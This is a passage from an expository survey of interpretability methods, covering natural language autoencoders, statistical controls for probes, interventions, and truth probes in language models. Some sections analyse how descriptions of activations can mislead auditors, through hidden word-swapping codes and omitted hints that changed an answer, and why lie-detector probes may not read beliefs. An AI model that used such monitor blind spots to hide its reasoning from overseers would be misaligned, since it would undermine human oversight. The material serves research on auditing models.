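The loss helps to explain why false details survive. If the text is about the Joseon dynasty, naming the wrong Joseon source still leads the reconstructor to an activation for Korean history, which is close to the right one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved.

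Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer for claims that a judge could confirm. Doing this throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly by making the text vague. Using the reward only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate with little loss of detail. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task to removing noise from an activation with the help of the description, which limited the growth of confabulation but did not eliminate it. Neither method directly checks claims about the model's own reasoning, which an auditor most needs to trust.

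### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the reconstruction score is the main criterion by which users judge these autoencoders. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no such score can guarantee that a reader will get the right meaning. Imagine that the verbalizer swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every rebuilt activation would be the same as before, but a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth. For any one-to-one rewriting $\sigma$ of the descriptions,

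$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V,$$

so the score cannot change.

The proof does not show that real autoencoders use such codes, and there is evidence that they mostly do not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did almost as well as before. Denamganaï gave descriptions of a Qwen model's activations to a Gemma model's reconstructor, which separated true accounts from false ones as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. With descriptions of Gemma's activations, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's in some tests, so Gemma's describer and reconstructor may share a few private conventions.

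A description in ordinary English can still be false. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started an autoencoder on implausible descriptions. After training, its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as a normal autoencoder's 0.70, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal one.

### Line-ups of true and false accounts

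Denamganaï also measured how much a reader learns from the descriptions. He took 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, such as its topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model read the autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to choose the true account.

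The score $A$ is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. Some false accounts may look suspicious even to a judge with no useful evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from a different conversation, which gives a floor $A_0$. The gain is

$$G=\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

which is 0 if the right description adds nothing and 1 if it makes the judge perfect. For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 12 per cent. If every line-up had contained all eight rivals, these scores would mean that the judge picked the true account about 32 per cent of the time with the right description and 22 per cent with the wrong one. For Gemma, the gain was about 25 per cent. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92 to 100 per cent.

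The judge did much better when the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 for Qwen, with a floor close to one half. The descriptions therefore contain enough information to tell which conversation an activation came from, but usually too little to tell whether a particular claim about it is true. Šekrst and Geld make this distinction when they write that the method identifies an activation without explaining it.

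These results fit the claim of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that themes are usually right, because a correct theme can pick out one conversation among several unrelated ones. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found further support by combining activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the expected answer ("queen" in this example) and almost none contained the subtracted word, so the verbalizer was clearly responding to the activation and not just writing something plausible.

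The line-ups are also harsher than Anthropic's way of working, because the judge saw only one description of one activation and could not look for recurring points. Some of the missing details may not have been in that activation, since a simple linear decoder that predicted the conversation's content from it did little better than the descriptions.

The larger gap in the case for themes is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them only against the input text, which an auditor can read anyway. Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that descriptions can add to what the text offers. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a piece of prose. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions brought out information that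 the model had encoded but could not report when asked. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so the descriptions did not reveal anything that a stronger model would have missed in the text.

### The hint that the descriptions left out

Denamganaï's second experiment concerned why a model gave its answer, which could not be determined from the conversation. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured option D. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases and can be told apart only by a separate run without the hint. That run gave Denamganaï ground truth about the cause of the answer.

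A linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished the cases fairly well, with AUCs on two sets of questions of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. After Denamganaï removed cases that a judge could solve by knowing the correct answers, no method using the descriptions gained more than 8 per cent in deciding whether the hint had caused the answer.

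The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe was trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while the verbalizer was not told what to look for. Denamganaï also chose the position in the text where the probe worked best for Qwen, and descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. An Activation Oracle for Gemma did no better, but its only prompt was "Describe this text", which doesn't mention the hint.

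Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B, using a mark beside one of the options as the hint. Their improvements to the autoencoder raised most of its other scores but not its score on this test. They suspect activations contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe suggests that activations contain at least some of this information. The descriptions in his experiment had accurate themes, but an auditor reading them would not have suspected that a hint had changed the answer.

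## Testing whether a decoded signal is real and whether the system uses it

A decoder can score well for reasons that have little to do with how a brain or network works. The score may be luck, or the decoder may have learned the task by itself, with little help from the activity. The information may also be present in the activity without affecting anything the system does. Researchers have developed checks for each of these possibilities.

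### Chance findings in a dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. For each of 8,064 voxels, they compared the signal while the photographs were showing with the signal during rest. The signal differed significantly in sixteen voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

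They had called a voxel significant if its p-value was below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one when there is nothing to find. At the common threshold of 0.05, pure noise passes one time in twenty, so a researcher who tests 10,000 voxels of noise gets about

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 = 500$$

false hits. The stricter threshold used for the salmon still lets through about eight voxels in 8,064. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false hits tend to come in clusters, which makes them look more convincing.

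One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 voxels, each would need a p-value below 0.000005, and the risk of even one false hit would be at most 5 per cent. A milder remedy limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of false hits among all hits. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 voxels really respond and all of them pass the 0.05 threshold. About 485 of the other 9,700 also pass, so most of the hits are false. A 5 per cent limit would allow only about one false hit in twenty. Bennett and colleagues tried a correction of each type, and no active voxels remained in the salmon, even when they relaxed the limit to 25 per cent.

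These corrections were already well known. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues report that 193 of the 260 relevant fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used a correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used one.

They also warn against selecting voxels and measuring their effect with the same data. Suppose researchers correlate 10,000 noise voxels with a personality score in 20 people. The 500 or so that pass the 0.05 threshold all have correlations stronger than 0.44, because nothing weaker would pass. Reporting the average strength of these correlations would make noise look like a strong effect.

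Scoring a decoder on held-out data prevents this mistake, but only if the researchers don't also use those data to choose what to report. Someone who trains probes for 40 concepts at each of 32 layers has 1,280 results, and about 64 of them will pass the 0.05 threshold by luck.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as AI research's equivalent of the dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained copy of BERT, a language model from 2018. Some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but other results from untrained networks are far too strong to be explained by luck.

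A probe can decode sentiment from an untrained network because random layers scramble their input without erasing it. The network still gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, and the probe can learn from labelled reviews which vectors go with negative reviews. The network is like the retina in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's example of the cat and the dog.

Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network with many untrained ones, rather than with guessing. The researcher computes a score $T$ for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and repeats the whole procedure on $B$ copies with random weights, which gives the scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

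$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If none of 100 copies does, $\hat p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, it is 8/101, or about 0.08, and the result does not pass the usual threshold.

They tried this test on three kinds of information, with 100 untrained networks each time:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT was far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the untrained copies. The later layers did show a growing lead.
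- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were significantly better.
- For the location of places, they used Pythia-160m, another small language model, and randomised its layers but kept its trained word vectors. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random ones.

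The test shows that a probe could have obtained as much information about sentiment or grammar from the words, so its success is no evidence that training taught the network to work out these properties. The other layers may still contain that information. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to detect negative reviews, but it matters a great deal for claims about what a network has learned. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, too, find seemingly meaningful features in untrained networks.

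Besides using a network with random weights as a comparison, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers, or use a copy of the network saved partway through training. Each comparison tests something different, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which one they used.

### What the probe learned by itself

A probe is a small trained model, and with enough weights it can memorise the answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels.

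Hewitt and Liang's main example was predicting parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 part-of-speech labels. "Dog" might be labelled a verb and "run" an adjective, and each word kept its label wherever it appeared. These labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

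| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels almost as well as the real grammatical ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammatical information. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

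Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

Subtracting the control-task score doesn't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the network's, because a good score on that task may come partly from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48 per cent of such random labels right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, though other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation for the high score is that activations encode which word the network is processing, and the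 random labels depend only on that word.

A control task also has to test for the shortcut researchers are worried about, which isn't always memorising words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUC was still about 0.26 to 0.28 higher than the control's on average, so they detected more than the position.

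### Information the system does not use

Even a probe that passes all these tests may have found information that plays no part in the system's behaviour. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose it reads a description of an apple and predicts whether the apple is sweet or sour. Let $c$ be 1 for a red apple and −1 for a green one, and let $s$ be 1 for a large apple and −1 for a small one. The activation is

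$$h = (c+s,\; c-s),$$

and the network answers "sweet" if the two numbers add up to more than zero. A colour probe takes half their sum, and a size probe takes half their difference.

| Apple | Activation | Colour probe | Size probe | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, red | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Sweet |
| Small, red | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 | 2 | Sweet |
| Large, green | (0, −2) | −1 | 1 | −2 | Sour |
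| Small, green | (−2, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 | Sour |

Both probes are always right, but the sum equals $2c$, so the answer depends only on colour. Swapping the two numbers changes the size that the activation encodes without changing the colour, and the answer stays the same. No test for chance or memorisation would reveal that the answer doesn't depend on size, because the activation does encode size.

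Trained networks can behave in a similar way. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) concerns small transformers that process sequences of balanced brackets, where researchers can calculate each bracket's nesting depth exactly. Linear probes could decode the depth, even for sequences unlike those in training, but removing the directions the probes used barely affected the models' behaviour.

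In larger models, too, a probe's accuracy at a layer may not predict how much effect changing the activations there will have. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could tell two tasks apart perfectly at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles pictures and text. This was easy because the tasks used different vocabularies. Changing the activations, however, had its largest effect at layer 5.

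### The dispute over decoding brains

Neuroscientists had been debating the same issue for years. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Like Kriegeskorte and Douglas, they take "represents" to imply that the system uses the information.

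The dictum has a serious defence, which is that the brain needs information in a form it can use. The cells that send signals from the eye to the brain carry everything the visual system can use, including whether the picture shows a cat, but no single later neuron could extract "cat" from them in one step. On this view, the visual system rearranges the information until later areas can use it. A neuron that receives signals from many others can, roughly speaking, compute a weighted sum of them, as a linear decoder does. So if a linear decoder can extract the information, a later brain area could too. This is also why many neuroscientists distrust more flexible decoders, which could find information in a form the brain cannot use.

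Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too, because they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. They cite a study of visual motion by Kiley Seymour and colleagues, in which a decoder trained on fMRI scans was right 86 per cent of the time with V1 and 65 per cent of the time with V5, an area specialised for motion. Yet most neurons in V5 respond to the direction of motion, but fewer than half in V1 do. A later study found a bias in how early visual areas respond that could explain why decoding works better there.

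Failing to decode something can be equally misleading. Julien Dubois and colleagues scanned monkeys and couldn't decode a face's identity from certain brain areas, although recordings from single neurons show that these areas strongly represent it.

The defence works better for artificial networks because their later layers receive the same numbers as the decoder, while later brain areas do not. Even there, it only shows that a later layer could extract the information. The last step of the apple network, for example, could have used the size but didn't.

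Comparing decoding with behaviour gives some evidence about whether the brain uses the decoded information. In 2007, Mark Williams and colleagues scanned people who were judging shapes. They could decode the type of shape from both early and later visual areas, but decoding from the later area worked only on trials where the person answered correctly. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the later area. Ritchie and colleagues consider this kind of evidence useful but insufficient, since an area may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They find it more convincing when a psychological model predicts behaviour from the detailed structure of the activity. For example, people recognise an object faster when its activity pattern is further from the decoder's dividing line between categories, though this is still a correlation.

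### Changing the state and observing the behaviour

An intervention tests use more directly. In a network, researchers have three main ways to intervene:

- They can remove something from an activation, such as a direction or a neuron's output, to find out whether the behaviour depends on it.
- They can add a direction, to find out whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.
- They can copy part of an activation from one run into another, which is called patching.

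If a researcher patches the apple network by replacing the colour in the activation for a small green apple with that of a red one, (−2, 0) becomes (0, 2), and the answer changes from "sour" to "sweet". Replacing the size instead gives (0, −2), and the answer stays "sour". Subtracting the toxicity direction from GPT-2 and changing Claude's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" were similar interventions. A good experiment also includes a random change of similar size for comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance will alter a network's output.

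Brain researchers have much less precise tools. Magnetic pulses from outside the skull briefly disturb a patch of cortex containing millions of neurons. Surgeons can stimulate the exposed brain with electrodes, and researchers can study people who have permanently lost brain tissue to strokes or injuries. None of these methods can change one pattern of activity in a region and leave the others intact.

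Still, even a crude intervention such as brain damage can correct a conclusion drawn from a decoder. In 1983, Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman who could barely see motion after damage to both sides of her brain, in a region that includes V5. Liquid pouring from a teapot looked frozen to her, though she could still recognise colours and objects. The fMRI decoder did better with V1 than with V5, but her case is much stronger evidence that people need V5 to see motion.

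### Removing parts of a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used interventions to examine a probe for truth. They showed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and other subjects, and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each. A probe on layer 20 separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

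To find out which parts of the activation mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the features in two ways. The first was by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. The second was by how much a tiny change in the feature's strength would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both, though chance would give fewer than one.

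They then removed small groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that were high in both rankings changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changes weren't a sign of general damage. The table gives averages over five repetitions with groups of 16 features.

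| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the model's ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the first group using both each feature's direction and how active it is, because a feature only affects the score when it is active. A feature with $w\cdot d_i = 0.9$ and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with $w\cdot d_i = 0.3$ and a strength of 5 adds 1.5.

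The paper's title suggests a more general conclusion than these results support. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the direction does affect the model's behaviour. But the researchers could not identify the important features from the probe's weights alone. The difference between the groups was smaller when they chose the features with one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Features high in both rankings then changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, and those high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5 per cent. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

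Removing these "truth" features did not make the model honest either. In a test with 800 statements, removal changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True" rather than towards answering correctly.

### How interventions can mislead

Removing part of a system may have no effect because the system has a backup. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network in which two units, A and B, copy the same input, which is 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who silences B finds that the network still works and concludes that A produces the output, while another who silences A concludes that B does. Both explanations fit the evidence equally well and are equally simple.

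A different intervention shows that both A and B affect the output. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. Setting B to 1 instead has the same effect. This is easy to show only because the network is tiny. In a large network, the backup may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

The bracket experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the models also store the depth in another form. Researchers can check by training a new probe after the removal, as the title of *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) recommends.

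Interventions that do change the behaviour can also mislead, because they may put the system in a state it never reaches by itself. Suppose a researcher silences the first neuron of the apple network. The answer then depends only on the second number, $c-s$, which is still 2 for a small red apple but 0 for a large red one, so the network can no longer classify large red apples. Size affects the answer only because the silenced neuron no longer cancels it out, but the researcher might conclude that the intact network uses size to judge sweetness.

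Even when the effect is real, the researcher may have mislabeled the changed state, as may have happened with the toxicity direction.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran into all these problems in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, when they applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip whose design is known. The chip powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, and they treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

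They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, although a neuroscientist with this result might conclude that one was. Each transistor is part of some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, which one game needed and another did not.

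Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Some responded strongly to it, as a neuron in V1 might respond to an edge. But they knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness, and they suspected that the activity merely differed between stages of the game.

When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some closely matched real signals in the chip, including its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but they didn't explain how the chip reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the result, which is what an engineering student would learn about it.

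Jonas and Kording concede that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, and that they observed the chip only as it started three games. Artificial networks also differ from a processor, since they learn their weights from data and often keep working when they lose a unit. But the methods produced misleading results even with perfect recordings and interventions, so the usual excuse that the recordings were too poor or the interventions too crude doesn't apply.

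The Donkey Kong transistor would pass a strict test for use, because the game fails whenever someone removes the transistor. Its name is wrong, though, and testing more games would probably show this. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as the same addition at every step. They consider it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find a task that requires only one brain function. With a language model, researchers can at least write pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect and run each as often as they like.

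## Reading beliefs rather than concepts

A decoded signal can be real, and the system can use it, without being a belief. The toxicity direction in GPT-2 affects what the model writes, for example, but it doesn't correspond to anything GPT-2 takes to be true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three things that a researcher might hope to read from a system:

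- A concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".
- A proposition, which is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large".
- A propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition. The system might believe it, want it to be true, consider it 25 per cent likely, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even reading the whole proposition would not show what the system believes, because a system that represents an earthquake in a certain city may believe that the earthquake has happened or may have it as a goal.

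Sparse autoencoders mostly identify only concepts. Verbalizers produce whole sentences, some of which attribute attitudes to the model, but that style comes from the verbalizers' warm start.

To read propositions rather than concepts, we need to know which concepts belong together. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, all four concepts are active in the model, and a list of them doesn't show who lives where. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together the probes output statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers considers this suggestive but far from a method that could find propositions of every kind. The probes also recover only what the text states, whether or not the model believes it.

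### Stored beliefs and thought logging

Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even when not using them, from occurrent judgements, which a person is making right now. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France is dispositional. In a neural network, occurrent judgements would be in the activations and dispositional beliefs in the weights. Nearly all methods for reading networks use activations, so they have the same difficulty with dispositional beliefs as brain scans do.

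Researchers can edit the weights, though. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located the layers of the language model GPT-J that matter most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Changing the weights there made the model answer "Rome" and advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But in later research, an edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences, so the edit changed something narrower than a belief.

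Chalmers calls a full readout "thought logging". A thought logger would take in the complete computational state of an AI system and output a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. A better version would also record the system's reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it.

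No log of a system's beliefs could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. He thinks even this will take decades. Probes need separate training for each proposition and don't obviously extend to goals. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

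### Four standards for a belief

A thought logger would need a rule for deciding which internal states are beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should mark true statements as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language similarly begins by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining.
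- **Coherence.** If the representation marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false. Rephrasing should make no difference, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise nobody could use it on a subject where they don't already know the answers.
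- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

Their example of use is a model that gives advice about going out in the rain. If researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommended taking a newspaper instead, this would be evidence that the representation works as a belief. In general, use is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on the system's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things.

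*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses an analogy to explain why an accurate probe may not be reading a model's beliefs. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what he believes, and he invests his own money according to his own views. A probe's answers could likewise depend on a model's internal states but differ from its beliefs, because training rewards the probe only for accuracy.

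### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. The probes also worked fairly well on subjects absent from their training data, which suggested that the probes were detecting a general representation of truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta, and added a test in which they negated statements such as "The earth orbits the sun." About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows the accuracy of probes at three late layers. The probes in the last column were trained on the original version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies.

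| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes did worse than guessing when their training data contained no negations. They were apparently responding to something that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

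Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid the need for labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs consisting of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. It trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The loss doesn't depend on which statement is true, so the method trains the probe for coherence alone.

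A probe that only detects the word "not" does very well by this measure. If it gives 0.97 to every plain statement and 0.03 to every negated one, its loss is 0.0009. A probe that tracked truth but was only 80 per cent confident would do worse, with a loss of 0.04. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to hide which statements contained a negation, and reported accuracies often above 80 per cent on various tasks. But when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the same method and adjustment to simple facts and their negations, accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, their probe gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035.

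Better adjustments might fix this problem, but coherence cannot single out truth. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not both, equals 1, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would be just as coherent as a probe for "true". The same holds for any other property combined with truth. Labels don't remove the ambiguity either, because researchers can only label statements on which nearly everyone agrees.

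Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) addressed the standard of use by asking a model whether statements were true while shifting its activations along the directions they had found, from the "true" side to the "false" side or the reverse. This changed the model's answers. But statements about cities had a somewhat different truth direction when they contained a negation, which counts against both coherence and uniformity.

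### Why negation reverses a probe

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by describing truth with two directions. In their model, the activation for a statement is

$$a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau\,\pi\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $\pi$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Truth shifts the activation by $t_G+t_P$ in a plain statement and by $t_G-t_P$ in a negated one.

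Suppose $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,2)$. A probe trained on plain statements may learn the direction $(1,2)$. In a negated statement, truth shifts the activation by $(1,-2)$, which changes the probe's score by $1-4=-3$, so true negated statements score lower than false ones. If $t_P$ shrinks to $(0,0.5)$, the probe learns $(1,0.5)$, and truth raises its score on negated statements by $0.75$, so the probe works on both kinds of statement.

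*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this change within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10 per cent. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. In the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated and the probes also worked on negated statements.

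A probe at the right layer can therefore handle negation. But the choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of an older model and more flexible probes.

Poulis and colleagues also found that the direction that separates true from false when the model simply reads a fact is almost at right angles to the one that does so when a prompt asks whether the fact is correct. Probes trained on facts failed when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. A probe trained on such statements had an AUC of 0.82, so the activations contained some of the information, but one trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57. Arithmetic with several steps caused similar problems. In some of these cases, a small model may not have worked out the answer, so the probe may have failed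 because there was no belief to detect.

### The best truth probes

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested truth probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is good evidence of uniformity, but the fictional statements make it doubtful that the probes read beliefs. The dataset labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although nobody who knows the book believes it happened. A probe that responds the same way to this statement and to a true one about the boiling point of water may be tracking whether a statement is correct by the standard that applies to it.

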